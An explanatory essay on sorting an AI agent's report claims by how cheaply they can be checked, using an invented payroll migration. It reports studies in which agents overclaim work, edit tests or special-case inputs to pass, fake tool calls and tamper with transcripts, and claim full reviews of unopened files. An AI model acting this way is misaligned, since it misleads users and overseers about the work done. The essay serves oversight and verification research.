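# Sorting an AI agent's claims by how cheaply they can be independently checked

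## What an agent's report says and what counts as checking it

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an AI agent in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) as an AI system with tools, meaning ways to run code, call other programs or send messages. An agent combines a language model, which can only write text, with ordinary software called a scaffold or harness. When the model writes a request in a fixed format, for instance to open a file or run a command, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result to the model as more text. Each such request is a tool call. The model reads the result and makes another call, sometimes repeating this for hours, until it writes a closing message to the user.

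That closing message is the agent's report, its account of what it did and what resulted. The transcript is the complete record of the run, including every tool call, every result and whatever the model wrote in between. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "outcome" for the state of the world once the agent stops, which is distinct from both the report and the transcript. Its example is an agent that books flights. The agent can say in its last message that a flight is booked whether or not the database holds a reservation.

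Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) point out in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* that the agent writes the plan and report in its transcript, while the scaffold logs the tool calls as they happen. Because the agent doesn't control how the log describes those calls, a reader can check the report against the log.

Few users do this, and length is one reason. In the 5,851 real coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed, the median session had 59 actions and the median report contained four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven, and a language model that saw only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log. Reports from sessions whose code a developer later had to change were barely thinner than the others, so a thin report is only a weak sign that the code will need changing.

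The other reason is that people don't want to read logs. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they rarely watched an agent at work. Some read every line of code that mattered, but many relied on the plan they had agreed with the agent, on test results, or on a quick look at a summary of changes. Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, observed four engineers using a coding agent and found that their attention dropped as the text accumulated. None of them could say afterwards how many functions the new script contained. The sample is tiny, but usage data show a similar pattern. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code, its coding agent, let it act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience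 did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they had not stopped watching altogether.

Reading an agent's whole trace helps less than one would hope. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave twelve people a web-browsing agent that displayed every step. One task was to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve attempts ended in a wrong answer. The researchers later built a better display that helped people find errors faster, but their verdicts were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before.

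So the report matters a lot, and it is often wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found a false or unsupported claim in 37% of the 435 reports annotated for the study. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "overclaim" for one kind of false claim, a report of work that the agent's own transcript shows it did not do.

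### A report on a payroll service

An invented example will make the rest easier to follow. A company asks a coding agent to move its payroll service to a new database and to find out why the old one was slow. Some hours later the agent writes:

1. The test suite exited with code 0.
2. 1,204 of 1,204 records migrated.
3. The new configuration file parses against its schema.
4. The new routine never reads outside its buffer (proof attached).
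5. Lock contention caused the earlier slowdown.
6. This design is the better trade-off for your users.

An exit code is a number that a program returns when it stops, and 0 conventionally means success. A schema formally describes which fields a file must contain and what may go in them. A buffer is a fixed-size block of memory, and a program that reads past the end of one may crash or leak data. Lock contention means that parts of a program are waiting for exclusive access to the same data.

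The sentences are all worded with equal confidence, but a developer could settle the third in under a second and might argue about the sixth for a month.

Yang and colleagues define a claim as a checkable statement within a report. Sentence 6 doesn't fit that definition well, because reasonable people could know all the facts about the design and still disagree. To include it, we can define a claim slightly more widely, as a statement in an agent's report that could be true or false, or that a reader could accept or reject, on its own.

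### What makes a check independent, and what it costs

An independent check is a procedure that settles a claim without relying on the word of the agent that made it. For sentence 1, a developer can rerun the test suite or find the exit code in the scaffold's log. Asking the agent whether it is sure doesn't count, and neither does reading an excerpt the agent picked out. In one of the sessions that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent ran a tool that looks for faults in code, filtered the output down to one line (236 files checked, no fixes applied), and reported "All clean." The line was genuine, but it showed only that the tool had run, and a later check found a formatting error.

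Sometimes the log alone is enough to settle a claim. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich give the example of an agent that reported that all tests passed when it had searched through the test files but never started a test runner.

Checking cost is the computing, human time, delay and access that one independent check requires. A check may need little of one and a lot of another. Counting the rows in two databases, the obvious check on sentence 2, takes a computer a moment but requires permission to query everybody's salary, which the person reviewing the agent's work may not have. The cost also depends a great deal on what does the checking. In Anthropic's comparison of ways to grade agents, checks in code are fast and cheap but can reject valid answers in an unexpected form. Checks by a language model handle more variety, but they cost more and need calibration against human graders. Human experts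 are the standard for quality, but they are slow and expensive.

It also helps to separate the time it takes to set up a check from the time each use takes. If set-up takes time *S* and each check takes time *c*, checking *n* claims takes *S* + *nc* in total, or *S*/*n* + *c* per claim. Suppose writing the schema behind sentence 3 takes four hours, comparing a file with it takes no noticeable time, and a person needs ten minutes to read a configuration file. The schema breaks even at the 24th file. For a single file, the schema isn't worth writing unless an error in that file would be very damaging.

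### How a check can be wrong

A false pass occurs when a check accepts a false claim. Suppose the migration copied one employee's record twice and dropped another's, so the second employee goes unpaid. The new table still has 1,204 rows, so the count matches and sentence 2 passes.

Yang and colleagues found similar real cases. One agent rebuilt a plugin, ran a 19-millisecond start-up test that used a stand-in for the real program, and assured the user that the plugin should start normally. It hung when the user tried it. Another agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had passed on the previous version, which was still running. In both cases the check worked as designed but didn't test what the agent claimed.

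A false alarm is the opposite error, in which a check rejects a true claim. A validator that still uses last year's schema might reject a good configuration file and so contradict sentence 3. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses a language model to compare reports with the records of the work. It flagged a claim that an installation command had created a certain file, because nobody had looked at the folder afterwards. The file had been absent before and the command had succeeded, and the human annotators accepted that the command normally creates this file. Whether a rejection is a false alarm can depend on exactly what was claimed. Anthropic describes a test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen. The test marked this as a failure, which was a false alarm if the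 claim was "I solved the customer's problem" but not if it was "I did what the test's designers had in mind".

A check is sound if it rarely or never accepts a false claim, and complete if it accepts every true claim that is properly supported. Either property is trivial to get alone, since a check that rejects everything is perfectly sound and one that accepts everything is perfectly complete. If the agent forgot to attach the proof for sentence 4, a program that checks proofs will reject the sentence even if the routine is safe. This doesn't count against the program's completeness, because the claim wasn't properly supported.

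For checks that are less strict than a proof checker, both properties are matters of degree, and one can measure them as rates:

- soundness error = P(the check accepts, given that the claim is false)
- completeness error = P(the check rejects, given that the claim is true and properly supported)

FaithDetector failed to flag about 13% of the claims that annotators had judged unfaithful, and it flagged about 2% of the faithful ones. About 3% of the claims it did not flag were unfaithful, which is lower than the 13% because most claims were faithful to begin with. The language model that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used to decide whether a log supported a claim did much worse. They coded 99 claims by hand and found 63 unsupported, of which the model had accepted 37. They drew no conclusions from its verdicts. The two studies used different models and different samples, so the difference between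 their results doesn't measure progress, but it shows that "a model compared the report with the log" can describe a fairly good check or a nearly useless one.

The trusted base of a check is everything that must work correctly for a passed check to mean that the claim is true. For sentence 1, it includes the test runner, the scaffold that logged the exit code and, if a developer reruns the suite, the machine it runs on. For sentence 4, it includes the proof checker and the formal statement that stands in for "never reads outside its buffer", because a valid proof of a different statement would not establish the claim. For sentence 6, it consists mostly of someone's judgement.

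People tend to trust more than they realise. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant used the agent to order a pizza with some extras. The text log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, which made the log part of their trusted base. The log was wrong, as the browser showed only two items in the cart.

### When checking is cheaper than doing

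Some answers take far less effort to check than to find. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), calls this the asymmetry of verification and sorts tasks by how strongly it holds. Solving a sudoku means trying many candidates against the constraints, but anyone can confirm a finished grid in a minute or so. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as finding it, because the natural way to check is to add them again. Other statements take far longer to check than to make. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years.

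The claims in the payroll report span the same range. The agent may have searched for hours to find the proof behind sentence 4, but a proof checker only has to follow the steps. Rerunning the tests for sentence 1 takes as much computing as the first run, though looking up the exit code in the log takes almost none. Sentence 5 resembles the diet example. It took a moment to write, but to check it someone must reproduce the slowdown, remove the contention without changing anything else, and measure again.

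Wei mostly compares the effort of checking an answer with the effort of producing a correct one. The reader of a report also has to consider how much harder a sentence can be to check than to write. Sentence 4 without its proof would have taken the agent no more effort to write than sentence 5 did, but it would have been very hard to confirm, because "never" covers every possible input. Even a million harmless runs would not prove it, though one bad input would refute it. For the same reason, Wei seems too generous in another example, which holds that a layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works properly. A layperson can quickly check that the page loads and the photos appear, but nobody can tell by clicking around that no stranger will ever see a private photo.

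The asymmetry is not fixed, and Wei's most practical point is that preparation can increase it. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition maths problem at a glance. With a set of tests that covers enough cases, a programmer can judge a solution without reading its code. In terms of cost, this is paying more for set-up in order to pay less per claim. It doesn't always get all the way: to check answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", Wei notes, a list of famous ones would help, but many correct answers would not be on it. (Wei also derives from all this a "verifier's law" about which tasks AI can learn.)

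Preparation needs checking as well, because a test suite becomes part of the trusted base of every claim that rests on it. If an agent writes both the code and the tests, the tests are not an independent check. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that AI could draft the tests so long as humans reviewed them and took full responsibility for them, and that with good enough tests nobody would need to look at the code at all. That condition is hard to meet. Tests can also have the opposite fault of rejecting every correct answer. To guard against this, Anthropic recommends writing one solution that is known to work and confirming that it passes every check.

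Sentences 2 and 5 may become impossible to check unless somebody counts the rows in the old payroll table before the agent deletes it and measures the slow service while it is still slow.

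## Six kinds of claim and the costs that separate them

Each sentence in the payroll report needs a different sort of check. A tier is a group of claims that the same sort of check settles at a similar order of cost, and the six sentences stand for six tiers:

1. Recorded events. Something happened at a particular point in the run, and a log that the agent didn't write, or a repeat of the action, can settle whether it did. ("The test suite exited with code 0.")
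2. Counts. A stated collection contains a stated number of things that pass a mechanical test, and a fresh count settles it. ("1,204 of 1,204 records migrated.")
3. Parses. A file or text fits a formal description of its format, and a program that compares the two settles it. ("The new configuration file parses against its schema.")
4. Certificates and proofs. A precisely stated property holds, and the agent has supplied extra data with which a simple program can confirm it. ("The new routine never reads outside its buffer", with the proof attached.)
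5. Empirical judgements. The claim is about facts, but no record, count or calculation to hand settles it, so somebody has to weigh evidence. ("Lock contention caused the earlier slowdown.")
6. Value claims. Something is good, better or acceptable, and people who agreed on all the facts could still disagree. ("This design is the better trade-off for your users.")

| Tier | What settles it | Who or what checks | Typical cost | Trusted base | Unproved after a pass |
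|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded event | An independent log, or a repeat of the action | A program, or a person with the log | Milliseconds for a lookup; a rerun costs as much as the first run | The logger and the machine | That the event means what the reader takes it to mean |
| Count | A fresh count | A query or short script | Seconds, plus permission to read the data | The query, and the list of what there was to count | That each item is correct, and that these were the right things to count |
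| Parse | Comparison with a grammar or schema | A parser or validator | Under a second, once the schema exists | The validator and the schema | That the values in the file are right |
| Certificate or proof | A mechanical check of the supplied data | A checking program, with experts for the formal statement | Seconds to hours of computing, plus expert time | The checker and the formal statement | That the formal statement captures what the reader cares about |
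| Empirical judgement | Evidence that somebody weighs, often from a new measurement | An expert, or a model that someone has tested against experts | Minutes to years | The judge, the data and the choice of comparison | That no other explanation fits as well |
| Value claim | A decision by the people whose standards count | Users, or whoever answers for them | Minutes to months, sometimes without end | The choice of who decides, and what they knew | That other people would agree, or the same people later |

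The estimates of checking effort are rough and assume a checker who already has the tools and the access. A claim's tier also depends on what the agent provides with it. If the agent had not supplied a proof, the claim about the buffer would be an empirical judgement, and a reviewer would have to read the routine, test it and decide how far to trust it.

There is no standard classification of agents' claims, and other work divides them differently. *Pramana* (2026), a proposed protocol for networks of agents, has four types (measurement, inference, analogy and citation). *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, has six, based on whether a claim needs evidence and where in the report that evidence is. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) also has six, adapted from a classification of ways of knowing in the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy. They include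 claims taken directly from a tool's output, claims inferred from that output, and claims based on a search that found nothing.

Where a claim came from is useful to know, but it is a poor guide to what checking will cost. "The three invoices add up to $940" and "Lock contention caused the earlier slowdown" are both inferences, and the first takes a pocket calculator. Basu's software checks an inference by confirming that its premises exist, so "Alice seems stressed" passes if there are emails from Alice. That adds less than 15 milliseconds to a response, but it settles only a recorded event. (Basu accepts this: the software labels the sentence as an inference and leaves the rest to the reader.)

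*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for grading agents' work that more closely resembles the six tiers. The system compares exact claims, such as a stored savings goal of $20,000, mechanically with the source. It sends claims that need interpretation to a language model that sees only the claim and the passage the claim cites.

### Computing, expert time, delay and access

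The table runs from claims that take little effort to check to claims that take a lot, but the order is rough because effort isn't a single scale. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one program checked it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds, using 64 processor threads and about 50 gigabytes of memory, and that another needed nearly 28 minutes on 80 threads.

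Those minutes gave no assurance that the Lean statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) relies for that on experts in Lean and number theory, who had carefully vetted the definition. The definition was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, so the proof could use the experts' earlier work. An agent that proves something about a payroll routine will seldom have a vetted definition to use, so somebody will usually have to write and read a new formal statement.

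Gathering evidence can account for most of the cost of checking a claim. *VEX-Bench* (2026) measures how hard it is to check misinformation written by language models. With Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 as the writer, an article cost 1.4 cents to produce and an estimated 17.9 cents to check, including 11.5 cents for web searches. Delay is a separate obstacle, because more computing would not shorten the years that a trial of Wei's bison-and-broccoli diet would take.

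*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the gap between the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying it will widen. In the paper's model, automation gets cheaper as computing does, but human time and slow feedback limit how far the cost of verification can fall. As a result, agents in the model can do more and more work that people can't afford to check.

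Machines have already taken over some of the checking that people did, though. Sanayei and colleagues compared five automatic graders on 100 runs by a personal-assistant agent, using 2,586 criteria that people had marked as met or unmet. Their own grader cost $298, or about 11.5 cents per criterion, and scored 0.96 on F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both misses and false alarms. A grader that read only the agent's final response cost 3 cents per criterion and scored 0.65. The most expensive grader cost 80 cents per criterion and scored 0.92, so a higher price didn't always bring a higher score. People still had to label all 2,586 criteria before the graders could be scored, and Catalini and colleagues warn that models which check other models may share their blind spots.

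One check is clearly less demanding than another only if it needs less of at least one resource and no more of any other. Otherwise, the better choice depends on which resources the checker is short of. A company with idle servers and one overworked database administrator should prefer an overnight rerun to a ten-minute question for the administrator, but the question is better if the servers are busy and the administrator has time.

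### Confirming and refuting

The work needed to check a claim also depends on the result. The same search tests both "some file in this project contains a password" and its negation, "no file in this project contains a password". Finding one password is enough to confirm the first claim and refute the second, but the opposite result requires checking every file.

Suppose there are *N* files, *k* of them contain a password, and a reviewer opens them in random order. If *k* is at least 1, the reviewer will open (*N* + 1)/(*k* + 1) files on average to find the first password. With 10,000 files, that is about 5,000 if one contains a password and about 1,000 if nine do. An agent that reports a password can name the file, so the reviewer has to open only that one. If the agent reports that there are no passwords, the reviewer has to open all 10,000 files to confirm it, because no single file can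 show that the rest are clear.

Philosophers of science know a stricter version of this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that nobody can definitively show that "unicorns exist" is false, because there is always somewhere else to look, and that nobody can conclusively verify "all swans are white". A project folder can be searched completely, so confirming that something is absent from it is possible but takes more work than confirming that something is present. But agents often report an absence after a much smaller search than their wording suggests. An agent that searched for the word "password" and got no results has established only that the search found no matches, and it would have missed a file with the line "pwd = hunter2".

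Refuting a claim isn't always easy either, because the observation behind a counterexample may be unreliable. A flaky test is one that can pass or fail on the same code. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026), a study of the OpenStack software project, cites a Google finding that flakiness caused 84% of the cases in which a test went from passing to failing after a code change was merged. A developer there who took one such failure as proof of a new bug would usually have been wrong.

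### What a claim must name before anyone can check it

Some statements are too vague to confirm or refute, however much work goes into checking them. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) lists what must be fixed before anyone reaches a verdict. The list adapts the preconditions of an assurance engagement, in which a practitioner tests somebody's statement against set criteria. A claim must name its policy (the standard it applies, including the version), its scope (which actions, over what period), the records that would settle it, and who writes those records. The records must be obtainable, and there must be a decision rule.

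Zhao gives the invented example of a firm that says of its email agent, "a person approves every external email". The auditable version covers only emails with attachments that the agent sent to outside addresses in March. It states that each complied with version 3 of a policy, which requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment beforehand through a separate authorization server. The auditor needs the agent's log, the server's log of approvals and the mail gateway's log of deliveries. If the server's log is complete, one delivered email without an approval contradicts the claim. To support the claim, the auditor must match every delivery to an approval. If a record needed for either verdict is missing, the claim is undecidable, and the auditor says which record is missing.

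Zhao also proves that the agent's own log is never enough to establish support. For example, an agent might send two approved emails in March and log both, or it might also send a third, unapproved email and leave it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so a rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict, and "supported" would be wrong in the second case. Signing the log doesn't help, because a signature protects only the entries that are there. The proof assumes that an agent may omit actions but never logs one it didn't take, which is generous given how often agents overclaim. The result holds without this assumption, because dropping it only adds more histories that can't be distinguished from the log alone.

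Here are the same conditions for two sentences of the payroll report, with invented details:

| | "1,204 of 1,204 records migrated" | "Lock contention caused the earlier slowdown" |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Every field in the new row equals the old one, with rows matched by employee number (migration rules, version 2) | With the contention removed and nothing else changed, the median request takes under 200 milliseconds |
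| Scope | All rows in the old table at 18:00 on the day of the move | Payslip requests during the two weeks of complaints |
| Records and writers | A copy of the old table, made by the database administrator; the new table, as the administrator reads it | Response times from the company's monitoring service; timings from a developer's reconstruction of the old service |
| Decision rule | One missing or altered record contradicts the claim; a match for every record supports it | At least nine of ten trials under 200 milliseconds support the claim; fewer contradict it |
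| Undecidable if | Nobody kept a copy of the old table | Nobody can reproduce the slowdown |

A short script can now check the migration claim, and the check is stricter than before because matching by employee number catches duplicated and dropped employees that equal row totals would hide. The claim about lock contention is now narrower and easier to test, but it is still an empirical judgement, because someone has to decide whether the reconstruction resembles the old service closely enough. Fixing the rule in advance also matters more for this claim, because a developer who had already seen the timings could pick a threshold to fit them.

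The claim "This design is the better trade-off for your users" can't be checked until somebody sets a policy for what counts as better, and for which users. Without that policy, there are no records to look for.

Zhao hasn't tested the method on real audits, so we don't know how long such a worksheet takes or how often auditors would agree on one. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of claim that end up without a clear answer. A claim is "unresolved" if someone looked and the evidence couldn't decide the matter, and "not evaluated" if nobody looked. If a list leaves both kinds unticked, readers can't tell which claims are worth another hour of work.

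### Sentences that belong to several tiers

"All tests pass" reports an event, that the test runner ran and returned 0, and a count, that every test in the suite ran and none failed. Most people who read the sentence want to know whether the software works, and for that they also rely on an unspoken judgement that the tests cover what matters. The recorded event can itself be misleading, because a build system sometimes marks a job as successful although the job didn't do its task. *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026) describes earlier research on these silent failures, which found that ignored exit codes were among the most frequent causes.

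A flaky test makes trouble for the word "pass" itself. "The test passed at 14:02" is an event, while "the test passes" is a prediction about future runs. Kim, Khoramrokh and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software*, ran the test suite of a quantum computing library 10,000 times for each of 23 releases, which took about 70 years of processor time. They found 62 flaky tests, with a median failure probability of about 0.0009 per run. If a test fails with probability *p*, independently each time, the number of runs *n* that gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure is

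*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*),

which is about 3,300 for *p* = 0.0009. Nobody reruns a test that often before accepting an agent's work. Reading the test's code instead doesn't seem to help. According to *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026), programs that try to recognise flaky tests from their code do no better than always guessing the more common answer, once the researchers remove shortcuts from the benchmarks. And 10,000 clean runs on one machine still leave a judgement to make about other machines. Kim and colleagues describe their own figures as lower bounds, because they didn't vary the timing or the order of the tests.

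"There are no security holes" is harder still to check. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that a break-in shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because a break-in may still happen later. A reviewer can check a list of stated goals, such as that the server rejects expired logins, and can sometimes prove that a certain attack can't succeed, given assumptions about what the attacker is unable to do. An attacker might still do something that isn't on the list. The claim therefore combines some events, perhaps a proof, and a judgement that the list is long enough, which no check can fully confirm.

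Herley is mainly concerned with the reverse claim, that a particular precaution is necessary for security. No observation can refute this claim, because refuting it would require a system that lacks the precaution and is known to be secure. Herley reports using a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this doesn't prove whether a stronger password is necessary. An agent makes the same kind of claim when it reports, "I had to disable the old login page to keep the system secure."

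A count can also depend on unstated judgements. One of Basu's examples is "you have 3 emails from Alice about the deadline". A program can count the emails from Alice, but someone has to read them to decide which are about the deadline. To confirm the number, that person must also read the emails the agent left out. The work of checking a count is therefore the work of deciding whether one candidate belongs in it, multiplied by the number of candidates.

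In each of these cases it helps to split the sentence into parts and ask which of them the reader relies on. Suppose there are *k* such parts, and the cheapest adequate check of part *i* costs *c*ᵢ, in whatever unit the checker cares about. The sentence is true only if all its parts are. Any check that confirms the whole sentence therefore confirms each part too, and can't cost less than the cheapest check of that part. So

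max(*c*₁, …, *c*ₖ) ≤ cost of confirming the sentence ≤ *c*₁ + … + *c*ₖ.

Confirming a sentence takes at least as much work as confirming the hardest part that its reader relies on. At most, it takes as much work as checking every part separately, and it can take less when parts share evidence. Sanayei and colleagues group criteria that depend on the same evidence, which is largely why their grader finished ten runs in 17 minutes while a rival took 71.

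How much a reader has to check depends on which claims they rely on. An auditor who needs to know only whether the tests ran can check just the log, but a manager who is about to release the payroll service also has to check the judgement about test coverage.

Refuting a sentence can take much less work than confirming it, since one false part is enough. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) examined ten bug fixes that agents in a live system had reported as done. Four of the reports failed a mechanical check of the identifier and code location they named, so nobody had to understand the bugs to reject them. Ten reports from one system are weak evidence about agents in general.

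People who delegate work can split it in advance. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes "contract-first decomposition". As *DelegateEval* (2026) summarises it, if a subtask's result would be too subjective or too complex to verify, the delegator keeps dividing it until tests, proofs or another suitable check can establish that each piece is complete. This is good advice where it works, but some parts of a task can't be divided into checkable pieces. For example, a delegator can split "this design is the better trade-off" into ten measurable statements about speed and cost, but those statements won't settle how much money the extra speed is worth.

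### Tiers change with the checker

One objection is that a tier isn't a property of a claim, because it changes with the tools and the context. *Intelligent AI Delegation* treats verifiability as a characteristic of the task, high for mathematical proofs and low for open-ended research. But until Alpöge released the Lean proof, "the Riemann hypothesis is true" was a matter of expert opinion, and a day later anyone with a big enough computer could check the same claim in minutes.

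How easily a claim can be checked also depends on its form. Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* that scientific papers take a lot of work to check partly because prose obscures which evidence supports which claim. Every reader has to work out these links again, so Ma wants authors to publish them once, as a diagram. In Basu's system, the software that runs the tools can sign a receipt for each call, and checking a claim against the receipts is almost instant. If someone else's software runs the agent, there are no receipts, and the checker has to fetch the cited pages again, which adds 200 to 500 milliseconds.

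The objection is correct, so claims should be sorted relative to a given checker at a given time. "1,204 of 1,204 records migrated" is a count for an administrator who has a copy of the old table, but an empirical judgement for an outside reviewer without access to salaries, who has to rely on indirect signs such as whether anyone has complained about a missing payslip. This makes the tiers less tidy, because a claim has no permanent tier, but it reflects the fact that each reader who has to act on a report has particular tools for checking it.

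Even the version of a tool can affect whether a claim can be checked. When Sutherland ran the checkers bundled with a recent release of Lean, two could not process the Riemann proof because they didn't support one of its constructions. A newer build of one of those checkers, con-leche, accepted the whole proof the same day.

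## Exit codes, counts and parses

The test runner sets an exit code when it finishes, and the operating system passes it to whatever started the runner, usually the agent's scaffold. Apart from 0 for success, each program defines its own codes. The Python test runner pytest, for example, exits with 1 if a test failed and with 5 if it found no tests to run.

An exit code may come from a different program than the reader assumes. Agents sometimes shorten long output by piping it through a second program that keeps only the last few lines, and by default Bash then returns the second program's exit code. The command `pytest | tail -5` therefore exits with code 0 even when tests fail, because `tail` ran successfully. If an agent runs this command and reports "exited with code 0", the report is accurate, but the code is from `tail` and doesn't show whether the tests passed.

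A developer can independently check the claim "The test suite exited with code 0" by looking up the command in a log or running the suite again. The log shows the exact command, including any second program, and the code it returned. It is reliable only if the agent can't edit it, and an agent with command-line access can often edit the files in its working environment. Smyth and colleagues mention a 2026 case in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried out ways of tampering with them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. A scaffold should therefore write its log somewhere the agent's tools can't reach.

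Rerunning the test suite shows whether the tests pass now, on a machine the developer controls, not whether they passed on the agent's machine at 14:02. Most readers care more about the current result, and running the tests on a clean machine also exposes code that works only because of a file the agent left behind. But if the new run fails, the developer still needs the log to find out whether the agent's report was false or something has changed since.

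### Passing the tests without doing the work

A genuine exit code from the right program can still mean little. The log shows which command the agent ran, so it's easy to see if the agent tested only one folder out of twenty. Weak tests are harder to spot because someone has to work out what they don't cover. An agent can also change the tests, or write code that passes them without doing what the user asked.

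Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents pass tests without doing the task as written. In *ImpossibleBench*, they took coding tasks from two established benchmarks and made the tests contradict the task. In one version they changed a single expected value. For a function that recognises prime numbers, the changed test might require that 7 is not prime. In the other version they added a contradictory copy of an existing test, so that no correct program could pass both. They told the agents to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent could pass only by disobeying these instructions, so every pass is false.

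OpenAI's GPT-5, the strongest model tested, passed 76% of the tasks from real software projects when one expected value in the tests was wrong, and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of the self-contained programming puzzles with one wrong value.

Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote a special case for the exact input in the test ("if x is 7, return False"), or counted the test's calls to a function and changed the answer on the second call. In one solution, GPT-5 wrapped a value in an object that compares as equal to any string, so two contradictory tests both passed. Anthropic's models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 used a mixture of methods.

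Edited tests are easy to catch, because a developer can restore the original test files and run the suite again. When Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only, agents could no longer edit them, but solutions that special-cased the tests still passed. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the agents then did worse on the original versions of the tasks. Using language models to look for cheating in the transcripts was not a reliable substitute, since they caught 86–89% of it on the puzzles but only 42–65% on the larger tasks. One model accepted a solution that did the opposite of what the task required because the agent said it was preserving "backward compatibility".

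All these models date from 2025 and could not pass honestly, so the rates don't estimate how often exit code 0 misleads in ordinary work. But the researchers also found edited tests and special cases in transcripts from the unaltered benchmarks, so the behaviour isn't confined to impossible tasks.

### The state that an agent leaves behind

Much of the work people give agents has no test suite. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveller who asks a support agent to add a quiet-room preference to a hotel booking. The agent looks up the reservation and says it has added the request, but the special-requests field is still empty, as the traveller discovers at check-in.

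In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) used ThinkingBox, a test environment for this kind of work, to run 18 models on 507 business workflows, 20 times each. The workflows cover retail, travel, car insurance and two kinds of internal support. Each has a starting database and an expected final one. When the agent stops, a program computes a hash of the final database, a short fingerprint that changes if any record does, and compares it with the hash of the expected database. The agent can reach the expected database by any route. Microsoft points out that a test requiring a fixed order of tool calls would reject an agent that sensibly looked at the support ticket first.

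Li and colleagues then worked out how many failures a less thorough check would have missed. They took 79,853 failed runs by 12 models:

| What a less thorough check looks for | Share of failed runs that would pass |
|---|---|
| The agent ended with a completion marker and no question | 85% |
| It also made a tool call that changes data | 81% |
| And the last tool result contained no explicit error | 67% |

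A check that looks for all of these signs therefore has a soundness error of about 0.67, meaning it accepts about two out of three failures. This doesn't mean that two thirds of the agents lied, because in 477 of the 507 workflows nobody graded the agent's message to the user. An agent that ended with an honest "I couldn't do this" could count among the 85%, and an agent that made the right change but described it wrongly would pass.

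A check has to cover the whole database, not just the field the user asked about. In 43% of the failed runs, the final database contained something extra, such as a duplicate record or a change to an unrelated customer.

Outside a benchmark, nobody has prepared the correct final database in advance. Another benchmark, *Agent-Diff* (2026), uses a method that is easier to use in practice. It compares snapshots of the whole environment from before and after the run to list everything that changed. For the payroll migration, an administrator could take a snapshot, let the agent work, and then look for any change other than the 1,204 new records. Somebody still has to decide which changes were supposed to happen, but reading a list of changes is much less work than reading the database.

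### "I read every file"

Agents also make claims about their own actions, which are recorded too. If an agent says it read every file in a folder, the transcript shows which files it opened.

Smyth and colleagues built a benchmark, OverclaimBench, around this claim. They gave agents five review jobs: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of infrastructure settings (100 files), a decision on whether to release a payments service (221 files), a check of mathematical proofs (240 files), and a work plan for a software team (519 files). Each job required a one-page brief and an account of how the agent had scoped its review. The researchers did not break any tools or withhold any files, and they kept each collection small enough to fit in the context window of every proprietary model. They ran twelve models 20 times on each job. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three jobs,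 which left 1,140 runs.

A program measured coverage from the transcripts. It counted a file as opened if at least one line unique to that file appeared in the result of a tool call, which is a generous test. Files opened by a subagent (a second agent that the first gives part of the work) also counted. If any file remained unopened, a language model read the agent's report and judged whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it out, or claimed a full review.

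The researchers had also planted between one and four defects in each job, such as an interface that returned full payment card numbers.

| Result | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and said so | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a full review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

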